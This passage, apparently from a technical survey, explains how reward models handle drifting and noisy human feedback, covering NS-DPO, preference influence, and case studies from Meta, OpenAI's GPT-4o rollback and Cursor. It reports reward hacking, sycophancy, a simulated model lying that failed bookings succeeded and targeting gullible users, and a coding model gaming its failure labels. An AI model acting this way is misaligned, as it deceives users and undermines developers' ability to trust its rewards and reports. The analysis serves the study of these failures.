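The discount factor, γ, is between 0 and 1. Comparisons from the latest time step have a weight of 1, and each step further back multiplies the weight by γ. At γ = 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight in about 14 steps. As γ approaches 1, the loss becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO) uses this loss with DPO's implied reward in place of r(x, y).

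### How quickly to forget

A low discount factor gives little weight to stale comparisons, but it leaves less data to average over. Suppose raters compare A with B ten times in each of 100 time steps, and the two answers swap utilities 20 steps before the end, so that the true difference is now −1. The last column gives the root mean squared error, which combines the remaining bias with the standard error.

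| Discount factor | Weight on comparisons since the swap | Estimated difference | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 20% | 0.57 | 0.06 | 1.57 |
| 0.95 | 65% | −0.27 | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 88% | −0.73 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| 0.86 | 95% | −0.89 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 100% | −1.00 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Without a discount, the model predicts with high confidence that people still prefer A. A discount of 0.5 removes the bias, but the estimate then depends almost entirely on the last few steps. The best discount also depends on how much data there is. With one comparison per step instead of ten, the standard errors roughly triple, and 0.9 becomes the best discount in the table.

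Discounting older comparisons makes the estimate less precise even when preferences don't change. If raters had preferred A throughout, a discount factor of 0.86 would have raised the standard error from 0.07 to 0.20, as if the developer had thrown away 87% of the comparisons.

A simpler alternative is a sliding window, which keeps the most recent comparisons at full weight and drops the rest. A window of exactly 20 steps has no bias here and a standard error of 0.16, which is better than every row in the table. But a window of 40 steps contains equal numbers of old and new comparisons, so it gives an estimate of zero. A window works best when the developer knows the date of the change, while a discount is less sensitive to a wrong guess about the date.

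### What the guarantee covers

Son and colleagues assume that the total change in preferences stays within a limit, called the variation budget, B, but they don't assume that the change follows any particular pattern. They measure the total change by adding up how far the parameters of the best policy move between consecutive time steps. One sudden jump can therefore use as much of the budget as many small shifts. In the bread example, the difference in utility moves from 1 to −1, so the total change is 2 if that difference is the only parameter.

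Their theorem sets the discount factor at 1 − √(B / (d × T)), where d is the number of parameters. With B = 2, d = 1 and T = 100, this gives 0.86, the best value in the table. The match is partly luck, because the formula doesn't include the number of comparisons in each step. The developer also has to know the budget in advance.

The guarantee concerns the expected shortfall in reward, compared with the best policy for present preferences. With high probability, this shortfall is at most of the order of

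d × √B × n^(−1/4)

where n is the number of comparisons and the expression leaves out logarithmic factors. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons. Standard results for fixed preferences have n^(−1/2) instead, so four times as many are enough. The proof covers a simple class of policies whose scores are weighted sums of features. It also requires enough comparisons at every time step and a starting policy that gives a wide enough range of responses.

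In this analysis, n grows with the number of time steps, so collecting more data means covering a longer history. If preferences keep changing at a steady rate, B grows in proportion to n, and the bound rises as n^(1/4) instead of falling. The guarantee is therefore useful when preferences change a limited amount, but of little use if they never stop changing.

### Simulated drift

In the NS-DPO experiments, Son and colleagues simulated preference change rather than observing it in human raters. They took existing datasets, assigned each comparison to one of 100 time steps, and changed the rule for choosing the winner partway through.

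For UltraFeedback, one reward model labelled the winners before the change and a second labelled them afterwards. The researchers trained a Llama model on these labels and tested it against the second reward model's labels. NS-DPO was up to about 20 percentage points more accurate than DPO. The gap was largest when the change came late and the two reward models disagreed on nearly all the winners. When they disagreed on 70% or fewer, the two methods were about equally accurate. In the kidney study, by comparison, choices on the least stable pairs reversed about 20% of the time, including reversals due to random error.

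In another test, the preferred answers to questions about world affairs shifted more gradually, from those of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted more than 60% of the final preferences correctly, against about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the time step to the prompt, without any discount, made little difference.

NS-DPO also matched DPO on UltraFeedback when there was no drift. The discount factor of 0.95 reduces 10,000 comparisons to the equivalent of about 3,900, which was evidently enough for that test. Discounting might have hurt performance more with a smaller dataset.

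On Anthropic's harmlessness data, the researchers gave NS-DPO an advantage by calculating its discount factor from the date of the change, which a developer would rarely know. The tests also treated the newest preferences as correct by definition. The results are good evidence that discounting works after a large change of that kind, but not that real preferences change so much.

Discounting can also almost eliminate the influence of old labels that still matter. If a developer collected judgements about dangerous requests only at the first of 100 steps, a discount factor of 0.95 would leave them with 0.6% of their original weight. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes offsetting this with an extra loss term that keeps the model close to earlier policies or preferences. The developer then has to decide which old preferences to keep.

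### Raters who learn what they like

In NS-DPO, an old label was correct when the rater gave it. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, study a different case, in which the true utilities stay fixed but users misjudge them at first and improve with experience. In each round t, the system offers two options, and the user's misjudgement, c_t, shifts the difference in utility:

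P(A preferred to B in round t) = σ(u(A) − u(B) + c_t)

The misjudgement in round t is at most K × t^(ρ − 1), where K is a constant and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the errors fade. If K is 2, ρ is 0.5 and each error favours B by the largest possible amount, the baker prefers A only 27% of the time in round 1, but 69% in round 100 and 73% in round 10,000.

One might hope that such errors do little lasting harm. Cheng and colleagues prove that they can be as damaging as arbitrary errors of the same total size. They measure the harm by regret, the total shortfall from always offering the best option. Over T rounds, no method can keep the worst-case regret below the order of

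d × max(√T, T^ρ)

where d is the number of dimensions in which the options vary. The limit holds even if the system knows ρ. When ρ is 0.5 or less, the √T term dominates, so the errors don't worsen the limit. At ρ = 0.75 over 10,000 rounds, T^ρ is 1,000 and √T is only 100.

In practice, a developer doesn't know how large the errors are or when they occur. Cheng and colleagues therefore adjust the learning rate of a method that gradually moves towards the options users prefer. If C is the total error, the regret is at most of the order of T^(1 − α) + T^α × C, ignoring constants and d, where the developer can choose any α above 0 and up to 1/4. A smaller α makes the method more tolerant of errors but slower to learn from accurate feedback. Unlike the discount in NS-DPO, this adjustment doesn't require the developer to decide which labels to distrust.

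Newer labels are better than older ones if people's preferences have changed or if people have learned what they like. But if raters get tired, the later labels in a session are worse, and discounting older labels would give these later ones the most weight.

### When the AI changes the preference

An AI system can also change people's preferences. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that emotional support from an AI shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen to receive it. Participants in the laboratory experiments stated their preferences immediately afterwards, so the effect may have been brief. Separating the AI's influence from changes that would have happened anyway requires longer, randomized experiments. The researchers ran one with OpenAI, in which people talked with an AI daily for a month about different kinds of topics.

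Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model such influence mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Reinforcement learning usually relies on a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and an action can change θ as well as the outside world. They call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process.

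One of their examples is about a man called Bob. At each step, the AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob begins with a strong dislike of conspiracy theories and scores each showing at −100. A showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further showing at +100. If the AI does nothing, he returns to his original self. Counting inaction as 0, the totals over five steps are:

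| Whose preferences count | Show conspiracy theories every time | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | −500 | 0 |
| Bob at each moment | +300 | 0 |
| Bob at the end | +500 | 0 |

Bob's original preferences favour doing nothing. His preferences at each moment favour influencing him, because four positive scores outweigh one negative score. His final preferences favour it even more, because his original objection no longer counts.

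We can't tell from the numbers whether the original preferences are the right ones. The same numbers could describe a reluctant runner who comes to love running, and most people would welcome the influence in that case. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story can reverse our intuitions while the mathematics stays the same.

Serving a person's original preferences can also lead to bad results. If Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, a system serving his original preferences would keep him one. Retraining it on his current views might not help, because he would ask for more conspiracy theories. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. A system that serves this ambition turns him into a poet who hates his life.

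Chatbot feedback involves the same choice. Carroll and colleagues suggest that maximising approval over a whole conversation, using thumbs after every reply, would roughly correspond to judging by the user's preferences at each moment, while using a single thumbs-up at the end would correspond to judging by their final preferences. These parallels rest on strong assumptions, including that the system can work out the user's cognitive state from the conversation.

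### How a discount can reward influence

Discounting old labels gives more weight to the later Bob. Suppose a developer compares two chatbots over ten months. One always gives bakers the explanation, A, and gets 62% approval every month. The other always gives reassurance, B, and gets 38% for the first six months. By then its users have come to value reassurance so much that B's utility rises to 2, which raises approval to 82% for the last four months.

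| How the developer averages the ten months | Explains (A) | Reassures (B) |
|---|---|---|
| By the users' original preferences | 62% | 38% |
| By current approval, all months equal | 62% | 55% |
| By current approval, with a monthly discount factor of 0.8 | 62% | 67% |

The slow persuasion gives no advantage when all months are weighted equally. With the discount, however, the reassuring chatbot scores better because most of the months in which its users disliked its answers get very little weight.

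Son and colleagues have a partial defence because a single run of NS-DPO learns from existing comparisons, so the policy can't gain anything by changing the people who made them. They see their method as prioritising present preferences, and they note that future users of the finished model will get one aligned to past preferences.

The defence is weaker when a developer repeatedly releases a model, collects labels, discounts the old ones and retrains. A version that has moved its users' preferences towards its own behaviour will get better labels in the next round, while objections from before the change count for less, even if nobody intends this. Carroll and colleagues show that a recommender system which always picks the item with the best predicted long-term result, such as keeping the user subscribed, can end up with the same policy as one that plans far ahead. This requires repeated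 retraining and accurate predictions, which may be hard to achieve in practice.

### Possible remedies

Keeping all the old labels at full weight would reduce the reward for influence, but it would also slow the system's response to legitimate changes in preference. The home baker who wants short tips after fifty loaves would keep getting explanations.

A developer could instead train the system to maximize only the reward for its next response, so that slow persuasion brings no reward. But some influence works immediately. Clickbait gets a click now and erodes the user's trust later, and this training ignores the later harm. Training over a longer horizon discourages clickbait, but it can also reward the system for building an addictive habit.

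Another option is to judge the system by the preferences people would have had without it. The chatbot should then give short tips to bakers who would have come to want them after fifty loaves anyway, but it should not give reassurance to bakers who want it only because the chatbot taught them to. A developer would need to estimate those preferences, for example by studying a group of people who don't use the chatbot. The approach also gives no credit for good influence, which is the purpose of a tutor.

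Carroll and colleagues propose a more cautious rule. An AI may influence someone only if the original person and every version of them that could result consider its policy at least as good as doing nothing. In their example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all think that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either career. In Bob's case, the rule allows only inaction. In the bread example, it would permit both answers if the baker always prefers either one to no answer, but it wouldn't help the developer choose between them.

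Carroll and colleagues examine eight objectives and find that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) mentions a broader proposal by Kanwal and Tran, who would make regulating AI's influence on human preferences the central problem of alignment. A developer who took that approach would have to measure how a chatbot affects its users' preferences, as well as how well it satisfies them.

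## What happens when a model is optimised for approval

A small systematic error in the reward model, with enough optimisation, can lead a chatbot to please people at the expense of helping them, even if nobody's preferences change. The best policy weights responses by e^(r/β), where r is the reward model's score and β is the penalty strength. As β falls, probability concentrates on the highest-scoring response, even if its score is only slightly higher than the others and the difference is due to an error.

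Suppose the chatbot sometimes gives a third answer to the bread question, C. It names the same causes as A and praises the baker's instincts, but doesn't explain how to tell which cause is responsible. Its utility is 0.8, a little below A's, but the praise leads the reward model to score it at 1.2. The error would be hard to spot in the labels, because it only means that raters choose C over A 55% of the time instead of 45%. The starting policy gives A and B 45% of the time each and C 10% of the time.

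| β | A | B | C | Average score | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 61% | 22% | 17% | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 62% | 0% | 38% | 1.07 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 38% | 0% | 62% | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| 0.05 | 8% | 0% | 92% | 1.18 | 0.82 |

At first the error does little harm, because training mostly replaces the vague answer B with better ones. Once B is gone, the only way to raise the score further is to replace A with C. The score keeps rising while utility falls, so a developer who sees only the score would think training was still going well.

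Best-of-N sampling has the same problem. The user gets C 34% of the time when it selects from four responses, and 81% of the time when it selects from 16. It uses only the order of the scores, so a lead of 0.01 would be as harmful as a lead of 0.2.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. Sycophancy is the habit of agreeing with or flattering users even when they are wrong. If a share p of the starting policy's responses are sycophantic, training changes that share by

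p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / m

where m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the sycophantic responses, m₀ is the average over the others, and m is the average over all of them. In the bread example with β equal to 1, this comes to 6.6 percentage points, which takes flattery from 10% to 17%. Because the formula averages exponentials, a few sycophantic responses with very high scores can raise the share even if sycophantic responses score worse on average. If the starting policy is never sycophantic, p is zero and there is nothing to amplify.

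### Meta's heart reactions

Han and colleagues tested this kind of optimisation on real users of Meta's chatbot. They chose heart reactions as the reward partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week. A rate of hearts ten percentage points higher went with 8% higher odds of staying, while the same difference in thumbs-ups went with 5% higher odds. These correlations may not be causal, since people who already like a chatbot may both give hearts and come back.

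The researchers trained their reward model on a million examples, 100,000 of which had a heart. Each contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message and the chatbot's response. They then tested the model on 5,000 later conversations, where it had an AUROC of 0.85. This means the model scores a randomly chosen response with a heart above a randomly chosen one without 85% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. But the two responses usually come from different conversations, so the model can do well partly by recognising when people give hearts, such as at a goodbye, without recognising which answer is better.

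A second test was closer to how a developer would use the model. The researchers used it to score responses from ten versions of the chatbot to the same 10,000 prompts, then compared each version's average score with the change in heart reactions when real users tried that version. The correlation was 0.95.

They then trained three policies with rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 each time, and only the weight on hearts varied.

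| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average score from the heart model | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Live heart reactions, compared with baseline | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The live gains come from about a million prompts for each policy. Per million prompts, the baseline earned about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about 1% to 19% for the moderate version and from 19% to 37% for the aggressive version. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent although one user can send many.

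Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little here because a Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero. The difference of 0.25 between the baseline and the aggressive version is easier to interpret. If the scores are on the right scale, a typical answer from the aggressive version would beat one from the baseline in about 44% of comparisons, a modest loss.

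Both versions trained on hearts became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot, which replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said "bye" turn after turn. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward through behaviour that does not serve the reward's purpose. Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version. But the moderate version also said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline, so it seems to have learned a milder form of the same behaviour.

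### Why accurate predictions did not prevent reward hacking

The reward model continued to predict hearts fairly well. Its average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, while hearts rose by 9.7% and 28% respectively. But hearts are a poor measure of whether a response helped. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, because people often give one as they leave. Saying goodbye sooner would not make the model more helpful.

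The goodbyes probably account for few of the extra hearts. The aggressive version produced about 20,800 more responses containing "bye" per million than the baseline did. If each was twice as likely as usual to get a heart, they would account for only about 20 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the gain must have come from other changes, most likely the warmer tone. The biggest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where warmth may be part of what people want. But the researchers also found that the reward model was poor at telling factual responses from false ones, so a cheerful response could score just as well when it was false.

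The correlation of 0.95 did not predict this, because the researchers had not trained any of the ten earlier versions directly on hearts. A version that is better in general may be more accurate, useful and pleasant, so it earns more hearts too, but training on hearts can raise hearts without those other improvements. The small number of versions matters less, although with only ten the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.99.

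Han and colleagues had checked that the reward model did not simply favour long responses, a well-known shortcut. The policies' responses stayed about the same length, so the check worked, but it could not detect a shortcut that nobody had thought to measure.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By 27 April the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

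As well as adding a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, the update changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

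A simple example with invented numbers shows how several harmless-looking changes can add up. Suppose the primary reward scores A at 1 and B at 0, but the thumbs reward scores A at 0 and B at 1.5 because users like B's reassuring tone. The developer gives the thumbs a weight of w and the primary reward a weight of 1 − w. With β at 0.1, the best policy changes as follows:

| Weight on thumbs | Policy's probability of A |
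|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99% |
| 0.3 | 92% |
| 0.4 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 8% |

If three changes each raise the effective weight of thumbs ratings by 0.1, testing any one alone would show a drop of about 7 points, but making all three together would cause a drop of more than 90 points.

Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users also tried the model in A/B tests, which give different versions to randomly chosen groups, and they seemed to like it. These tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so if users approve of flattery, a flattering model will do well in them, just as it does in training. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the signals from users were positive.

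In Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, four OpenAI employees said that users preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and to keep the conversation going.

The episode does not prove that training on thumbs makes models sycophantic, because OpenAI's account does not isolate the effect of the thumbs reward. Isolating it would require two versions that differ only in whether they use that reward, much as Meta's three policies differed only in the weight on hearts. The behaviour was also different, because Meta's chatbot learned to end conversations and OpenAI's encouraged users to continue them. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. That is plausible,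 but it is the developer's own diagnosis after the event.

### Training on simulated users

About five months before that update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown in simulation that training on user feedback could have much worse effects. The researchers used language models to play users who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They trained a small Llama model on this feedback with KTO, collected new feedback on the updated model, and repeated these steps. The model had been safety-trained and behaved well at the start in nearly all the tests, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds.

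| Type of conversation | What won approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking travel | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | A harmful choice that the user went on to enjoy | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

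The researchers also ran a version of the therapy conversations in which only 2% of users were "gameable", meaning that harmful responses could win their approval. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while treating the others properly. The users' background descriptions hinted at who was gullible, but the researchers report that the result held without that information.

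Being rare does not protect these users, because the formula for the best policy applies to each prompt separately. The response to a gameable user depends only on the scores for that user's conversation. The average approval rate would hardly reveal the problem. Suppose 90% of gameable users approve of a harmful response and 30% of a proper one, while 80% of other users approve of a proper response. Giving the harmful response only to the gameable 2% raises overall approval from 79.0% to 80.2%, which looks like a small improvement.

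Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety data, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the model switched from lying about the booking to steering users away from making one, which was harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change even in models trained entirely on gameable users.

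The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm and acknowledge that the advice scenario was unrealistic. Their experiments are good evidence of what optimisation can do when users reward harm, but not of how many such users there are. Later evidence from real users is mixed. The changes in Meta's live test were much milder, perhaps because training also rewarded helpfulness and safety. OpenAI's description of GPT-4o validating doubts and urging impulsive actions is closer to the therapy simulation, but it includes no evidence that the model singled out vulnerable people.

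### Comparisons reward agreement too

People also reward agreement when they compare responses, so training on pairwise comparisons instead may not solve the problem. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analyses the human comparisons in Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers described each pair of responses by 23 features, such as whether a response was truthful, and estimated how well each feature predicted the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of being chosen. Truthful responses were also more likely to be chosen.

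Shapira and colleagues tested what reward models learn from such data, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored all the responses with publicly available reward models. On about 30% to 40% of the questions, the responses that agreed had the higher average score. Best-of-N sampling then made the chatbot more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest, as the theory predicts.

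Raters' strong rejection of the worst flattery can outweigh their mild preference for agreement elsewhere, even if they side with the user in most comparisons. Suppose the response that agrees with the user beats the one that corrects them in 60% of comparisons for nine pairs out of ten, but in only 1% for the tenth, where the error is glaring. The agreeing responses win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds of winning are slightly negative, so a Bradley–Terry model that fits these preferences gives the corrections a higher average score.

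*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds a small average bias toward validating responses in Anthropic's data, Chatbot Arena and a third set of comparisons called Community Alignment. Ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where the user deserved agreement, so much of the apparent preference for validation may be a preference for correct answers when the user is right. Even a small average bias can matter, though, since a score difference of 0.2 was enough for C to take over in the bread example.

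The person giving the feedback may matter more than the format. Someone who believes a falsehood is likely to prefer a response that repeats it, and chatbot users always judge answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that feedback is more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the response. A paid rater has less reason to enjoy a response that overpraises a stranger's dense loaf of bread. The datasets above can't settle this, because visitors to Chatbot Arena write their own prompts and many of Anthropic's raters chatted with the model themselves. A proper test would have the same people judge responses to their own prompts and to other people's, using both approvals and comparisons.

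Paid raters are also harder to target with flattery, whatever the feedback format. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its response, so it can't tailor its flattery to that person. It can still learn tricks that work on most people. In a concurrent study with real annotators, Wen and colleagues found that RLHF can train models to mislead them about factual and coding questions.

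### What developers disclosed in 2026

By 2026, Meta had become more cautious about using reactions as a reward. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict whether users of Meta's social chatbots would continue the conversation, react with a heart or thumb, or write feedback. They concluded that these models were unsuitable as direct rewards in online reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

- **Delayed feedback:** users skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the reward favours long answers over questions.
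- **Ending bias:** thumbs-ups cluster at the end of conversations, where pleasantries and flattery are common.
- **Uneven ratios:** the balance of positive and negative reactions varies so much by activity that a model can score well by recognising romantic role-play, for example.
- **Earlier turns:** the model relies on how happy the user already seemed instead of judging the latest response.

The first two match the results of the heart experiment, where follow-up questions halved and goodbyes multiplied. Nie and colleagues kept annotators' comparisons as the main reward. They used only the predictions of thumbs-ups and continued conversations, and only to help choose which responses to include in the training data.

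They also describe an optimisation failure in the twelfth version of their model. On prompts from user traffic, their reward model scored this version's responses above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. Among real users, the share engaging with the chatbot barely changed and the amount they used it fell by 2.9%. The model also overused emojis. The researchers cite this failure as one reason not to optimise directly for user signals. However, annotators' comparisons supplied the main reward throughout, so using comparisons did not prevent the problem. The researchers now treat a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

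Cursor, which makes a coding tool, took the opposite approach. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes turning users' behaviour into rewards for a coding model and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In live tests, the model's edits stayed in the user's code 2.3% more often, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

Cursor's model learned two ways to hack the reward. The developers had been discarding examples in which the model sent an invalid command to a tool, so it learned to send one whenever it was likely to fail at the task. The policy created this selection bias itself, because its actions determined which of its failures got a label. The developers fixed the problem by counting invalid commands as failures. The model also learned to ask too many clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received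 no penalty for code it had not written, and the developers changed the reward to correct this. Meta's reward had discouraged questions, so the direction of the error depended on details of how each company turned behaviour into a reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that hacks are harder to get away with when the users are real, because people trying to get work done will notice them. This is convincing for code, which users can run, but less so for advice or conversation, where they may enjoy the hack. For example, the people who tried the new GPT-4o in A/B tests liked it.

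### Users or paid raters

The original reason for listening to users still holds despite these failures. Paid raters' guidelines may leave out what users care about. Users also know things that raters don't. For example, a baker who follows the chatbot's advice finds out whether the next loaf rises, while a paid rater can only judge whether the advice sounds right.

But the feedback has to arrive after the user has learned something about the result. A heart at the end of a pleasant chat mostly reflects how the chat felt. Whether an edit is still in the code later is a better signal than the user's immediate reaction to it, because it reflects how the edit turned out. Long-term satisfaction, which OpenAI promised to weight more heavily after the GPT-4o update, would be better still, but Han and colleagues warn that long-term outcomes, such as whether users return, are much harder to predict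 from a single response.

Meta's later work also weakens the claim that paid raters can't represent users. Nie and colleagues asked annotators to rank responses by how engaging they were, and seven of the eight models they released after launch raised engagement in week-long tests. The guidelines had brought the raters closer to what users respond to, without making users' reactions the direct target. But higher engagement doesn't necessarily mean that users benefit. Employees' accounts suggest that users also returned more often after the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI withdrew within days.

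## How to design a reward model for noisy and changing feedback

Users' approvals and paid raters' comparisons each contain information that the other lacks, so a developer may want to train one reward model on both. The simplest way is to assign each response a single utility and model approvals and comparisons as different functions of these utilities.

### One utility, two kinds of label

The design starts with an ordinary reward model, which takes a prompt x and a response y and estimates u(x, y). For approvals, the design adds a threshold for each rater i at each time t. Comparisons don't need a threshold, because it would apply equally to both responses and cancel.

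P(rater i approves y at time t) = σ(k × (u(x, y) − c_i(t)))

P(A preferred to B) = σ(u(x, A) − u(x, B))

The precision, k, is below 1 if approvals are noisier than comparisons and above 1 if they are steadier. If the labels are independent, their joint likelihood is the product of these probabilities, and its logarithm is:

Σ log σ(z × k × (u(x, y) − c_i(t))) + Σ log σ(u(x, y_w) − u(x, y_l))

The first sum covers the approvals, where z is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The second covers the comparisons. Training adjusts the utilities, thresholds and k together to maximize the total.

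Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, use nearly the same model, with a normal curve instead of a logistic one and a single threshold for everyone. They point out that the labels can't determine the unit of measurement. Doubling every utility and threshold while halving the precision of both formats leaves every probability unchanged. Setting the precision of comparisons to 1 fixes the unit, and giving response B a utility of 0 fixes the zero point. The data have to supply the rest:

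| Part of the model | Data that identify it |
|---|---|
| Difference in utility between two answers to one prompt | Comparisons of the two answers |
| Difference in utility between answers to different prompts | The same raters' approvals on both prompts, or comparisons across prompts |
| How strict one rater is relative to another | Both raters' approvals of the same responses |
| Change in a threshold over time | Repeated approvals of the same responses, with comparisons as a check |
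| Precision of approvals, k | Approvals of two responses whose difference in utility is known from comparisons |

For example, if raters approved of A 56% of the time and of B 44%, but preferred A in 73% of comparisons, k would be about 0.5. Pooling strict and lenient raters also flattens the approval curve, so a model with one shared threshold will estimate a lower k. Goldberger and Rudi accept this and treat differences between people as noise. They leave thresholds for individual raters to future work, so they did not test the term c_i(t).

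Most users click too rarely for a developer to estimate their thresholds separately. If thresholds vary between people with a standard deviation of 1, the population average should still make up at least four fifths of the estimate of a user's threshold after one click, and about 30% after ten. Without the population average, a model would estimate an infinitely high threshold for a user whose only click was a thumbs-down.

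The riskiest assumption is that both formats depend on the same utility. *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale* (Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues, 2019) tested this on human judgements of image quality. It modelled a rating as the image's true quality plus the observer's personal bias plus noise. The bias cancels out in comparisons, much as the threshold does. The paper assumed that ratings and comparison scores are linearly related, and supported this with existing and new data. Chatbot responses may fit less well, because ratings and comparisons picked opposite winners for 14% of the response pairs in Bansal and colleagues' study. A developer can first fit each format separately and check whether the two sets of scores agree. If they don't, a million clicks will outweigh ten thousand careful comparisons in the joint likelihood, even if the clicks favour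 flattering responses.

### Which labels to collect first

Goldberger and Rudi simulated a developer with a limited budget who wants to find the best few items in a pool of 10 to 160. Evaluators were right 75% of the time when approving or disapproving and 85% when comparing. A comparison cost two or three times as much as an approval. Their method chose each question based on the earlier answers. It spent most of the first half of the budget on approvals, to identify roughly which items were good, and then moved to comparisons between items near the cut-off for the best few.

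With approvals alone, wrong choices lost 1.34 to 15.9 times as much quality as with a mixture of approvals and comparisons. Comparisons alone did about as well as the mixture when they cost twice as much as approvals. When they cost three times as much, the loss grew by between 57% and 167% for comparisons alone and by between 43% and 88% for the mixture. Approvals are therefore worth adding when they are cheap enough, though this test also set the approval threshold where it is most informative, at the point where half the items pass.

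*Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment* (2026) similarly uses human viewers' ratings to set the overall scale and their comparisons only for pairs that the ratings left ambiguous. *LEHA-CVQAD* (2025) combines ratings and comparisons of videos under a Bradley–Terry model. Like the simulation, both projects score a fixed set of items, while a reward model also has to score responses that nobody has judged.

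Goldberger and Rudi also warn that a method that tries to reduce every kind of uncertainty will collect too many approvals. Approvals provide information about the average utility of all the items, which comparisons can't, but that average doesn't affect which items are best. A developer does need this information, however, when deciding whether any answer is good enough to show.

### Anchor items

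Anchor items are fixed responses that raters judge again at intervals. Suppose the two bread answers are anchors, and raters judge them singly and as a pair in January and again in June:

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Approve A | 62% | 38% |
| Approve B | 38% | 18% |
| Prefer A to B | 73% | 73% |

The log-odds of approving B have fallen from −0.5 to −1.5. The comparisons have held steady, so the difference in utility has not changed, and with k equal to 1 the threshold has risen by about 1. The standard error of this estimate is 0.33 with 100 ratings of B in each month, and 0.17 with 400.

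The developer can then correct the false tie that arises when all of B's labels come from January and all of A's come from June. Adding each month's threshold to the margin measured in that month gives the true utilities, which are −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 for B and −0.5 + 1.5 = 1 for A.

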